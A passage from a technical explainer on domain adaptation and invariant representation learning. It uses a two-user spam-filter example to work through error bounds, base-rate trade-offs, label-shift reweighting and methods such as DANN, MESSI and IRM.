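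Their bound makes the cause of failure clearer, but it isn't always tighter. On the original inputs of the counterexample, J is 0 if the class includes intervals, but the distance between the labelling rules is 1/2, because the target's rule labels every source input 1 and half of them have label 0. Zhao and colleagues also state the theorem for any class of classifiers, but it can fail if the class excludes the labelling rules. Suppose all of A's mail is good, all of B's is spam, the two users agree about every message, and the class contains only "always good" and "always spam". Then "always good" has zero source error and the bound's other two terms are also zero, but it misclassifies all of B's mail.

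Like J, the distance between the rules can't be computed without target labels. It also depends on whether the designer measures it before or after encoding. If two users agree about every message, the distance is zero on the original inputs, but an encoder can still create a disagreement in Z.

### Information loss and overlap

Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the encoder keeps one of two input features. Their inputs are points on a square, but the same structure can arise in email. Suppose half of each user's email is spam, and two features describe every message.

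| | Mentions building work | Asks for money |
|---|---|---|
| A's spam | no | yes |
| A's good mail | yes | no |
| B's spam | yes | yes |
| B's good mail | no | no |

User A is an architect whose good mail is about buildings, and user B is a lawyer who gets adverts from builders. Both count a message as spam exactly when it asks for money. An encoder that keeps only "asks for money" has marginal invariance, since the feature is on for half of each user's mail, and it allows perfect filtering for both. An encoder that keeps only "mentions building work" also has marginal invariance, and it allows perfect filtering of A's mail, because A's good mail always mentions building work and A's spam never does. But a filter trained on A's mail with this encoder misclassifies every message B gets, because in B's mail only the spam mentions building work.

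The second encoder fails because it gives the same Z to messages with different labels. The probability of spam at a given Z is an average over the messages with that Z, weighted by how common each is in the user's mail. Among messages that mention building work, A's are all good and B's are all spam, so P(Y|Z) differs between the users even though P(Y|X) is the same. The encoder has turned covariate shift in the messages into conditional shift in the features. Johansson and colleagues note that only an invertible encoder, one that never gives two different messages the same Z, rules this out for every pair of domains.

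But an invertible encoder can't always produce invariance. In the table, A and B share no kind of message, so if an encoder kept all four kinds apart, a good enough discriminator would identify the user every time. When domains don't overlap, an encoder can match them only by giving some messages from one domain the same features as some from the other, and those messages may have different labels.

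When the domains' supports (the sets of inputs that can occur in each) do overlap, matching may be unnecessary. Suppose work mail makes up 90% of A's inbox and newsletters 10%, while B has the reverse, and they agree about what is spam. A receives every kind of mail that B does, so counting each of A's newsletters nine times and each work message one-ninth of a time makes A's average error an unbiased estimate of B's. The encoder doesn't need to remove any information, though the estimate will be noisy if A has few newsletters.

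Distances between distributions don't measure coverage. Johansson and colleagues give two pairs of distributions, one in which the source covers the target and one in which it misses part of it. MMD is smaller for the second pair, which is the harder one for adaptation. They propose a bound that treats covered and uncovered inputs differently:

target error ≤ weighted source error + lack of coverage + η

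The first term of the bound reweights the source errors where the source density is at least a minimum chosen by the designer. The second term measures how much more of the target than of the source lies in regions below this minimum. The third term, η, is the extra target error that arises because the labels for a given representation Z differ between domains. It is zero for an invertible encoder, but in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample it is 1 while the other two terms are zero. Estimating η requires target labels. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that less invertible encoders tend to have a larger η, which would justify training the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the input. Such training would work directly against the domain penalty when the domains are far apart.

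They also tested DANN on digits, using the full MNIST set as the source and MNIST with more and more digit classes removed as the target, so the source always covered the target. DANN's accuracy fell steadily as they removed more classes. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than a network trained only on the source. Removing classes also changes the base rates, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

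To check whether the encoder had destroyed the information needed to recognise the target digits, they froze it and trained a new label predictor on labelled target images. This predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so most of the information was still there. But the test cannot rule out mismatched labels, because J depends on whether one predictor can serve both domains, and the new predictor only has to serve the target. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, a predictor trained on target labels would also be perfect, because it could learn the reversed rule.

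### When matching is enough

Matching guarantees that a predictor with low source error also has low target error if the relation between Z and the label is the same in both domains. When P(Z) and P(Y|Z) both match, the joint distribution of features and labels matches too, so every predictor has the same error rate on A's mail and B's. This condition cannot hold for users with different spam rates, because matching joint distributions imply equal base rates.

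Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, express this as an equation instead of a bound. For the best source predictor on a given representation, with loss measured as in DANN,

target loss = source loss + label divergence + feature shift

Label divergence is the change in loss from replacing the source's P(Y|Z) with the target's, and feature shift is the change from replacing P(Z). Suppose user A is the source and user B is the target, and at some value of Z, 80% of A's messages are spam but only 30% of B's are. A predictor trained on A's mail learns to output 80%, and its average loss at that value is 0.50 on A's mail and 1.19 on B's, even if the value is equally common for both users. DANN is designed to reduce the feature shift, but nothing in its objective controls the label divergence.

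Sometimes, though, matching features does lead the encoder to the ones that predict the label. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why DANN works from MNIST to MNIST-M, although no image could belong to both sets. The backgrounds differ, so the main thing an encoder can match is the shape of the digit, which determines the label. The mail example works the same way if B's messages never mention building work. The feature "mentions building work" is then on for half of A's mail and none of B's, so the domain penalty discourages the encoder from using it, while "asks for money" still matches. A's labels alone could not have settled which feature to use, but here B's unlabelled mail supplies the missing information, which is probably the best argument for the method.

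Feature matching can fail even when the labelling rule is simple in both domains. In Zhao and colleagues' example, one interval fits both domains together, and the encoder causes the failure. This weakens another defence of feature matching, which is that the counterexamples are artificial. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that someone could construct a labelling rule that a class of classifiers fits well in the source and badly in the target. They believed that this does not happen in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich class, because the rule is usually "similarly simple" in both domains. DANN's success on several image datasets gives their view some support.

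Another defence is that other methods have the same problem. In the original mail example, where B's adverts come from builders, both filters fit A's labelled messages and B's unlabelled ones equally well. Johansson and colleagues conclude that no method can choose correctly between such filters without a further assumption. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a guarantee from unlabelled data alone. The assumption is much easier to defend for MNIST-M, whose makers changed only the backgrounds, than for two people whose work affects both the mail they receive and what they want to read.

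Having several labelled source users helps because the designer can check whether the relation between Z and the label differs among them, but a new user may still be different. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which P(Z) and P(Y|Z) are the same across all the training domains and the classifier makes no errors there, but its error in the new domain is 1/2. The encoder outputs one extra bit, which is always 0 in the training domains and always 1 in the new one, and the label predictor gives the same answer whenever the bit is 1.

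A few labels from the new user are more informative. In the example with builders' adverts, ten labelled messages from B would be enough to expose the bad filter, which would get all ten wrong. The designer can also train on such labels. Ben-David and colleagues' 2009 paper analyses training that minimises

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

and proves that this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + J). The more weight the designer gives to B's own labels, the less the result depends on the divergence or on J, although a small sample of labels brings more sampling error. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values of α did better than using only source labels, using only target labels, or weighting every example equally.

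## Why does removing domain information cost accuracy when label rates differ?

If two users have different spam rates, any encoder that gives their mail identical feature distributions will cause filtering errors, and the difference in rates sets a minimum on how many. In the previous section, by contrast, the encoders that failed had alternatives that matched the features equally well and caused no errors.

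### The base-rate bound

Suppose 60% of user A's mail is spam, but only 20% of user B's. The filter computes its predictions from Z, so if Z has the same distribution for both users, the filter flags the same share of each user's mail as spam. The table shows the fewest mistakes it can make on 100 messages from each user.

| Messages flagged per user | Mistakes on A (60 spam) | Mistakes on B (20 spam) | Total |
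|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The total number of mistakes never falls below 40, the difference between the two users' spam counts. Raising the number of flags from 20 to 60 only moves mistakes from A to B.

For the general case, let a and b be the users' spam rates, p_A and p_B the shares of their mail that the filter flags, and ε_A and ε_B its error rates. Each mistake moves the number of flagged messages away from the true number of spam messages by at most one, so |a − p_A| ≤ ε_A and |b − p_B| ≤ ε_B. Going from a to b by way of p_A and p_B gives

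|a − b| ≤ |a − p_A| + |p_A − p_B| + |p_B − b| ≤ ε_A + |p_A − p_B| + ε_B

Under marginal invariance, p_A = p_B, so

ε_A + ε_B ≥ |a − b|

With spam rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the joint error is at least 0.4. If A is the source and the filter makes no mistakes on A's mail, it must misclassify at least 40% of B's. This holds even if A and B agree about every message and a filter could classify the original messages perfectly. In the upper bound from the previous section, matching the features reduces the divergence to zero but raises J, the best joint error, to at least |a − b|.

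The joint error can be much higher than the 40% bound. To reach 40%, the encoder has to treat the two users' mail differently. In the row with 60 flags, it gives 40 of B's good messages the same features as spam but keeps all of A's good mail separate, so it must be able to tell B's good mail from A's. Under textbook label shift it can't, because good mail has the same distribution for both users, and so does spam. Every encoder therefore has conditional invariance, and adding marginal invariance leaves Z with no information about the label. The best remaining filter labels everything good, which is wrong for 60% of A's mail and 20% of B's, giving a joint error of 80%, twice the bound.

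Some methods give each domain its own encoder. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the limit. The argument above uses only the predictions, so it still applies. Separate encoders could reduce the joint error under label shift from 80% to 40%, but no further.

### Partial invariance

Training rarely makes two feature distributions identical. The total variation distance t measures how far apart they are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of feature values, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The values of Z that the filter flags form one such set, so p_A and p_B differ by at most t, and

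ε_A + ε_B ≥ |a − b| − t

At a feature distance of 0.1, the joint error in the example is at least 0.3. The filter could flag 30 of A's messages and 20 of B's, in which case it would miss 30 of A's spam messages and make no mistakes on B's mail.

The distance t also determines the accuracy of the best possible discriminator, which is (1 + t)/2 on an equal mix of both users' mail, or 55% at t = 0.1. The bound reaches zero at t = 0.4, where this accuracy is 70%. A perfect filter needs features that allow a discriminator at least 70% accuracy, because the filter's output alone is enough to identify the user that often. Guessing "A" for every spam message and "B" for every good one is right for 60% of A's mail and 80% of B's, which averages to 70%.

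A trained discriminator can underestimate t, but the proof requires only the gap between p_A and p_B. The designer can measure that gap without labels by running the filter on both inboxes, but does not know B's spam rate.

### The Jensen–Shannon bound

The bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for domain adaptation uses a different measure of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

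D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose we pick user A or B by tossing a fair coin, then draw a value from that user's distribution. The divergence is the average number of bits of information the value gives about which user it came from. Its square root, d_JS, is a distance metric, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

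Write Y_A for the distribution of A's true labels, Ŷ_A for the filter's predictions on A's mail and Z_A for the features of A's mail, and likewise for B. The proof has four steps:

1. The filter computes its predictions from Z, and processing data cannot add information about its origin. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives d_JS(Ŷ_A, Ŷ_B) ≤ d_JS(Z_A, Z_B).
2. The triangle inequality gives d_JS(Y_A, Y_B) ≤ d_JS(Y_A, Ŷ_A) + d_JS(Ŷ_A, Ŷ_B) + d_JS(Ŷ_B, Y_B).
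3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, which for true and predicted labels is at most the error rate. So d_JS(Y_A, Ŷ_A) ≤ √ε_A, and the same holds for B.
4. Combining these gives d_JS(Y_A, Y_B) − d_JS(Z_A, Z_B) ≤ √ε_A + √ε_B. The right-hand side is at most √(2(ε_A + ε_B)).

If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, squaring both sides gives

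ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_A, Y_B) − d_JS(Z_A, Z_B))²

For spam rates of 0.6 and 0.2, M has a spam rate of 0.4. The two KL terms are 0.117 and 0.132, so the divergence between the label distributions is about 0.125. Under perfect invariance, the Jensen–Shannon lower bound on the joint error is therefore about 0.06, and the simple lower bound is 0.4. If the total variation distance between the feature distributions is 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon bound is at most 0.04, depending on how the features differ, and the simple bound is 0.3.

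Most of the looseness in the Jensen–Shannon bound comes from the last two steps. A filter that is perfect on B's mail and flags 20% of A's has an error rate of 0.4 on A. The distance between A's true and predicted labels is then 0.35, but step 3 replaces it with √0.4 = 0.63. Step 4 is exact only when the two error rates are equal. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the bound for a filter with perfect invariance and no source error, and puts the target error above half the divergence, or 0.06 here. Stopping before step 4 would double this to 0.125, still far below the true minimum of 0.4. The paper concludes that algorithms that seek invariance and low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. The simple bound supports this conclusion better than the Jensen–Shannon bound does.

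The simple bound is always stronger than the Jensen–Shannon bound under perfect invariance, but it can be weaker under partial invariance. Suppose A receives no spam, 10% of B's mail is spam, and Z is a single feature that is on for 45% of A's mail and 55% of B's. The base rates and the feature rates both differ by 0.1, so the simple bound is zero. The Jensen–Shannon bound is very slightly higher, at about 0.01, because a difference between 0% and 10% is easier to detect than one between 45% and 55%.

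### The same result for fairness

Algorithmic fairness researchers also train invariant representations, with groups of people in place of domains. A common goal is demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive predictions, such as loan approvals, to the same share of each group. A marginally invariant representation guarantees demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that any predictor with demographic parity has a joint error of at least the difference in the groups' base rates. The proof is the argument about p_A and p_B above, written in terms of total variation. The paper also shows that no larger bound could hold in general. If everyone in one group has label 1 and everyone in the other has label 0, a constant prediction has demographic parity and a joint error of 1, which equals the difference in base rates.

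At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference, which would be 20% in the spam example. The overall error rate can be much lower, because it weights each group by its size, whereas the joint error counts both groups equally. If B supplied only 1% of all mail, a filter that made no errors on A's mail and misclassified about 40% of B's would be wrong on about 0.4% of messages overall.

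Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off by predicting whether adults earned at least $50,000 a year, using 45,222 records from the 1994 US census. In these records, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They trained the same network with and without an adversary that tried to identify gender from the network's last hidden layer. The last column of the table shows the smallest joint error the bound allows, which is the 19.7-point difference in base rates minus the gap in predictions.

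| Weight on adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Joint error | Smallest joint error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The joint error rises with the weight, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but their bound explains little of the pattern. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 removed most of the gap in predictions and added less than two points of joint error. Raising it from 5 to 50 barely changed the gap but added 6.5 points. The network already made many mistakes without the adversary, so it could equalise its predictions largely by changing which mistakes it made. At the highest weight, the adversary's objective probably outweighed the income task. The network was then close to predicting a low income for everyone, which has a joint error of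 0.423.

Invariance might still be worthwhile if it made the model equally accurate for both groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of the label noise, the distance between the groups' features, and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. Reducing the distance therefore helps if the other two terms are small. In the census experiment, the adversary barely changed the difference in error rates, which was 0.115 without it and between 0.106 and 0.116 with it. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to label noise and to differences between the best rules for men and women.

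### The feasible region

The bounds above apply to any trained network. To examine whether another network could achieve a better trade-off, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) plot every possible representation Z as a point on a plane in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*. One coordinate is the number of bits of information Z carries about the label, and the other is the number it carries about the domain. The points that some encoder can reach form the feasible region.

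The constant encoder sits at the origin, with no information about either. The ideal corner has all the label information and no domain information, but it is out of reach whenever the label itself gives some indication of the domain. Two reachable points matter most:

- Z keeps all the label information and as little domain information as possible. The minimum is the amount that the label itself carries. For an equal mix of A's and B's mail, this is 0.125 bits, the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as before.
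- Z carries no domain information and as much label information as possible. The maximum falls as the difference in base rates grows. In the spam example, it is 0.57 of the original 0.97 bits.

The region is convex, so every point on a straight line between two reachable points is also reachable. To reach a point on the line, the designer tosses a weighted coin for each message to choose between the two encoders, and records the choice in Z. The designer can therefore test any trained representation by estimating its label and domain information from labelled data and comparing it with the line between the two points above. A better representation exists if the trained one has less label information than the point on the line with the same domain information, or more domain information than the point with the same label information.

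Zhao, Dan and colleagues applied the test to the same census data. They compared four representations: the score from a logistic regression, a set of linear features, the hidden layer of an ordinary network, and the hidden layer of the same network with adversarial training.

| Representation | Bits about income (more is better) | Bits about gender (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 |
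| Linear features | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Ordinary network | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| Adversarial network | 0.202 | 0.068 |

By their estimate, a representation could carry 0.628 bits about income and none about gender. All four are far from this, so they count as suboptimal under the test. But the calculation assumes that the inputs determine income and gender exactly, and a census form doesn't determine a person's income. Much of the shortfall may be due to information that no encoder could recover because it was never in the data. They note that the analysis can include this unavoidable error, though the formulas become more complicated.

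Comparing the methods with each other doesn't depend on that assumption. The ordinary network has more information about income and less about gender than either simple method, so both simple methods are suboptimal. The adversarial network has 0.014 bits less information about income than the ordinary network and 0.024 bits less about gender. This is better than randomly replacing some of the ordinary network's outputs with a constant, which would still leave 0.086 bits about gender at the same level of income information.

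Zhao, Dan and colleagues have an exact formula for the boundary only when the label and the attribute are continuous and the features meet a further condition, which holds if they follow a normal distribution. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, went further and calculated encoders that come close to the boundary. They choose Z to maximise

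(1 − λ) × dependence of Z on the label − λ × dependence of Z on the attribute to hide

Here λ runs from 0 to just under 1. They build the encoder from kernel functions, which are weighted sums of an input's similarities to the training examples, and measure dependence by the squared covariances between each feature and functions of the label or attribute. With these choices, the best encoder is the solution to an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved directly without training an adversary. The solution also determines how many features to keep, and that number falls as λ rises. The dependence measure detects every kind of relation only if the features are roughly normally distributed, so the resulting boundary is nearly optimal rather than exact.

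They compared this method with adversarial training on predicting employment from census data without using age, and on detecting high cheekbones in 202,599 photographs of celebrities without using age or gender. At a given level of invariance, the calculated encoders were considerably more accurate than the adversarial ones on every dataset. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training was therefore avoidable, but we can't tell from this comparison how much, because a different type of encoder might have done better still.

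An artificial dataset shows one way that an adversary can fail. For some inputs, the encoder receives the cosine of a random angle, and the attribute to hide is the sine of the same angle. The cosine determines the size of the sine but not its sign. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average sine for any given cosine is zero, and an adversary that minimises squared error does best by always predicting zero. It therefore doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping the cosine, even though the cosine reveals the attribute's size.

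A curve drawn through trained models is even weaker evidence about what is possible. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) plots such curves by varying the weights on six training penalties, and cautions that the curves show only the compromises reached by the designs it sampled. In one of its experiments, the model did not have to predict the measurements that depended on an irrelevant variable, and its features became nearly invariant to that variable without an invariance penalty. A classifier could identify the variable from the features only 25.8% of the time, against 25% by chance, while the features still explained about 94% of the variation in the system's future state under new conditions. However, the designers had to know in advance which measurements to leave out.

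### Accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues tested for the predicted loss on three datasets of handwritten and printed digits: MNIST, SVHN and USPS (handwritten digits from the US Postal Service). The frequencies of the ten digits differ between the datasets. The researchers trained DANN on four source–target pairs and recorded accuracy on the target throughout training.

In all four cases, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell. Accuracy on the source training data kept rising throughout. A designer without target labels would therefore have seen only improvement and had no direct way to tell when to stop.

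They then increased the difference in label frequencies. In one test, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used the full USPS set as the target. In another, they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The simple bound extends to more than two labels if the total variation distance between the label distributions replaces |a − b|. If the digits had otherwise been equally common, this distance would have been about 0.27 in both tests, so a perfectly invariant representation would have had a joint error of at least about 27%. Averaged over five runs, target accuracy again rose and then fell, and it fell more than in the original experiments.

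This pattern fits the theory, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The plots show accuracy without adaptation as a single horizontal line, so we can't tell whether an ordinary network's target accuracy would also have fallen with longer training on the source. The tests with larger differences in label rates also used more powerful networks, which may have contributed to the steeper decline. The encoder could also have matched some source digits to the wrong target digits, which can happen even with equal label rates. Training the same network on the same images, with and without balanced labels, would be a better test.

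### Limits of the bounds

These bounds apply to the joint error, but a designer may care about only one domain. A filter that flags 20% of each user's mail can be perfect for B if it misses two-thirds of A's spam. In practice, training shifts the errors to B, because only A's mistakes count towards the label loss. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why minimising source error under invariance increases target error. The conclusion depends on how closely the features match, and at a small λ they may differ enough for the bound to be zero.

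When base rates are equal, the bounds are zero even under perfect invariance. Matching can still fail in this case, as the one-dimensional counterexample in the previous section shows, but the trade-off in this section depends on a relation between label and domain. Partly for this reason, Sadeghi and colleagues chose labels that had a moderate statistical relation to the attribute they wanted to hide. Their results therefore don't indicate how large the loss would be for a typical pair of label and attribute.

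The bounds also don't prove that ordinary training does better. An ordinary filter isn't subject to this limit, but it can fail on B's mail for other reasons, such as relying on words that only A's correspondents use. If it misclassified 5% of A's mail and 50% of B's, its joint error would be 55%, worse than that of an invariant filter at the 40% minimum. Similarly, in the original DANN experiments, adversarial training improved transfer from SVHN to MNIST even though the digits have different frequencies in the two sets.

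In domain generalisation, as Zhao, Dan and colleagues explain, the bounds apply to the average error over the training domains, weighted by how much data each one supplies. They don't involve the new domain. The designer has labels for the training domains and can measure the loss there directly. Accuracy for a new user could still rise or fall, and the only way to find out is to test on labelled mail from users who were not in the training data.

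## Can a weaker kind of invariance avoid the loss?

A weaker kind of invariance can avoid the loss that unequal base rates cause, but the designer has to know more about the target domain to use it. If 60% of user A's mail is spam and 20% of user B's is, a perfect filter flags different shares of their mail, which breaks marginal invariance. It still satisfies conditional invariance, because it flags all the spam and none of the good mail for both users. However, conditional invariance depends on labels, and B's mail has none.

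### Matching features within each label

Conditional alignment replaces DANN's single discriminator with one for each label. One learns to tell A's spam from B's spam, and the other does the same for good mail:

E = label loss − λ × (domain loss on spam + domain loss on good mail)

CIDDG, a domain generalisation method, trains discriminators of this kind on several source domains, where the true labels are available. To adapt to B, the designer has to replace the missing labels with guesses, usually the label predictor's own output. CDAN, for example, gives a single discriminator the features combined with the predictions.

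When the true labels are known, conditional invariance can work whatever the base rates are. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) shows that if an encoder is conditionally invariant and no value of Z occurs with two different labels, some classifier makes no errors in either domain. If the labels overlap in Z, every classifier makes some errors in both domains.

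Guessed labels can undo this. In the earlier example, A's good mail always mentions building work and B's spam comes from builders. A filter that has learned "building work means good mail" mislabels every message B receives. None of A's spam or B's guessed spam then mentions building work, so the discriminators can't use that feature to tell the two users apart. But all of A's spam asks for money and none of B's guessed spam does, so the penalty pushes the encoder away from "asks for money", the feature that would allow perfect filtering.

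More ordinary mistakes cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the filter catches 80% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of good mail, for both users. Of B's 100 messages, it flags 16 that are spam and 8 that are good, so a third of B's guessed spam is good mail, while A's labelled spam contains none. Any new feature that separates spam from good mail will differ between those two piles, so the penalty makes the encoder less likely to learn it. If B's spam rate were 60%, like A's, only 8% of the guessed spam would be good mail, so the damage depends on the base rate as well as the filter.

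Some methods penalise both marginal and conditional differences, but with two labels and unequal base rates, only an uninformative Z can satisfy both requirements. Luo and Ren extend this conflict to any number of labels if the labels' feature distributions are linearly independent, that is, if no weighted sum of them cancels out. They treat this condition as the minimum for telling labels apart, but it is stricter than necessary when there are three or more labels. Suppose a feature is on for all spam, off for all personal mail and on for half of newsletters. If user A receives equal amounts of spam and personal mail and user B receives only newsletters, the feature is on half the time for both. It has both kinds of invariance, yet it perfectly separates A's spam from A's personal mail.

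### Reweighting for label shift

Even exact conditional invariance can leave a filter badly tuned for B if the base rates differ. Luo and Ren point out that this difference must be corrected separately, because an encoder changes only the features.

The usual correction is the weighting by label frequency that Kouw and Loog describe. If the spam rate is 60% for A and 20% for the other user, A's spam gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and A's good mail gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2. Suppose Z is a score that is high for 50% of spam, medium for 40% and low for 10%. For good mail, the shares are 5%, 25% and 70%. These shares are the same for both users, so conditional invariance holds.

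| Score | A's mail (60 spam, 40 good) | A's mail after weighting | B's mail (20 spam, 80 good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 spam, 2 good | 10 spam, 4 good | 10 spam, 4 good |
| Medium | 24 spam, 10 good | 8 spam, 20 good | 8 spam, 20 good |
| Low | 6 spam, 28 good | 2 spam, 56 good | 2 spam, 56 good |

Without weights, the best filter for A flags high and medium scores, because most of A's medium-scoring mail is spam. It makes 18 mistakes on A's mail and 26 on B's. After weighting, A's mail has the same composition as B's, so training produces a filter that flags only high scores. That filter makes 14 mistakes on B's mail, the fewest possible with this score.

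The weights require B's spam rate, which the designer can estimate without labels if conditional invariance holds. The first filter flags 90% of A's spam and 30% of A's good mail, so it would then flag the same shares of B's. It flags 42% of B's inbox. If b is B's spam rate, then 0.42 = 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b), which gives b = 0.2.

The estimate is wrong when the assumption is false. If B's good mail contains many invoices and the filter flags 45% of it instead of 30%, the filter flags 54% of B's inbox, and the same equation gives b = 0.4, twice the true rate. Weighting also becomes unreliable when a label is common in the target and rare in the source, because a few examples then carry most of the weight, and it is impossible when the label never occurs in the source, because there are no examples to weight.

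Reweighting can be combined with feature matching. In the 2020 paper that named "generalized label shift", Tachet des Combes and co-authors assume conditional invariance in Z instead of in the raw inputs, and allow the base rates to differ. A discriminator can then compare B's mail with the weighted version of A's. The weighting makes A's base rates equal to B's, so the lower bound on the joint error falls to zero. But matching the overall distributions doesn't show which of B's messages are spam, so the encoder can still swap the labels.

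Two error bounds show what the correction achieves. In Luo and Ren's restatement, Tachet des Combes and co-authors bound the difference between source and target error by

2 × (worst error rate within one label) × (distance between base rates) + 2(K − 1) × (difference in confusion rates)

where K is the number of labels and the last factor is the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular label for another. For the unweighted filter above, the worst error rate within a label is 30%, the base rates differ by 0.4 and the confusion rates are the same. The bound is 0.24, and the actual difference is 0.08. Luo and Ren's own bound replaces the first error rate with 1, which gives 0.8 here. They say that theirs is tighter when conditional shift is the main problem and there are more than two labels. With correct weights and conditional invariance,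 both sources of error disappear and the weighted source error equals the target error.

None of this is available in domain generalisation, because the designer has no mail from B to estimate a spam rate from. Weighting every training user's mail to a common spam rate, such as 50%, removes the conflict between marginal and conditional invariance among those users. But the new user's rate is still unknown, and in the example above, whether to flag medium scores depends on that rate.

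### Letting the target occupy part of the source's region

Relaxed alignment needs no labels or weights. It requires only that the target's features fall where the source has enough data. Write p_A(z) and p_B(z) for how common the value z is in each user's mail. Marginal invariance demands p_A(z) = p_B(z), and the relaxed version demands

p_B(z) ≤ (1 + β) × p_A(z) for every z

where the designer chooses β. At β = 0 this is marginal invariance again. A larger β lets B's mail concentrate in part of the region that A's mail covers. If the relation between Z and the label is the same for both users, B's error is at most 1 + β times A's, because no value of z where the filter makes mistakes can be more than 1 + β times as common for B.

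In the example, a perfect filter can satisfy the constraint only if β is at least 1, because good mail makes up 40% of A's inbox and 80% of B's. In general, the designer needs to know roughly how far apart the base rates are, or pick a generous value for β.

A generous value of β also permits many wrong answers. If a filter classifies all of A's mail correctly and flags 60% of it, then at β = 1 the constraint lets it flag anywhere from 20% to 100% of B's. The correct share is at the edge of that range, and the objective doesn't favour it. Relaxed alignment removes a requirement that made success impossible, but the source labels and chance still determine which of the remaining encoders is chosen. Relaxed alignment also doesn't prevent the failure in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where the features matched exactly and every target prediction was wrong.

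### Invariance shared by some domains

Even conditional invariance can be too strict when there are many training domains, because a feature has to behave the same way in all of them. Suppose "mentions building work" reliably indicates good mail for twenty architects but not for one lawyer. An encoder with conditional invariance across all twenty-one users has to drop the feature.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, turn this into a general argument. They consider an encoder that maximises

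I(Z; Y) − λ × sum over pairs of domains of I(Z; D | Y)

The first term is the number of bits that Z carries about the label. Each term in the sum is the number of bits that Z carries about which of two domains an input came from, given its label. That term is zero exactly when Z is conditionally invariant across the pair. Adding a domain adds terms to the sum, none of which can be negative, so the best achievable value cannot increase. If the encoder must make Z exactly conditionally invariant across every pair, the amount of label information it can keep cannot increase either.

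The number of domain pairs grows from 6 with four domains to 4,950 with a hundred users, so with a fixed λ the penalty soon dominates. But the theorem is weaker evidence against global invariance than it may seem. It assumes that I(Z; Y) stays the same when a domain joins. That isn't generally true on pooled data, since a new user with an even mix of spam and good mail can raise it. The designer also wants to lose some of the information, such as the name of an employer that identifies good mail for only one user. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on unseen domains rose as they added the first few training domains, then fell as they added more. The training budget was fixed, so less training per domain may explain part of the fall.

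Their method, MESSI, requires invariance only within groups of domains, and learns the groups during training. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router decides how much each of several sub-networks contributes to the output. For each expert, the method measures how much of each domain's mail with a given label the router sends there. It then penalises feature differences between two domains in proportion to

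σ(α × share from domain i) × σ(α × share from domain j)

Further penalties make the router strongly favour particular experts for each input, spread inputs across the experts, and keep the experts' features from duplicating one another. If σ is the logistic function, each factor is at least 1/2, so at least a quarter of the full penalty still applies to an expert for domains it rarely handles. The groups are therefore less sharply separated than the theory assumes.

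Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy than strong baselines on standard benchmarks. Their argument for subsets covers groups with different labelling rules P(Y|X), but the model cannot adapt its labels to users who disagree about the same input, because the router receives only that input. If an architect and a lawyer receive the same builder's advert, the router sends both copies to the same experts and the model gives both the same label.

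### Making the predictor invariant

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, move the requirement from the features to the predictor. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one predictor is the best possible in every training domain. With Φ for the encoder, w for the predictor and R_e for the loss in domain e, the objective is:

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training domains, subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in each domain separately

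For squared or logarithmic loss, the average label at a given feature value must be the same in every domain where that value occurs. P(Z) and P(Y) can both differ between domains. The method needs labels from every training domain, so it belongs to domain generalisation.

Their first example has two inputs, one that causes the label and one that results from it:

- X₁ is random with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
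- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

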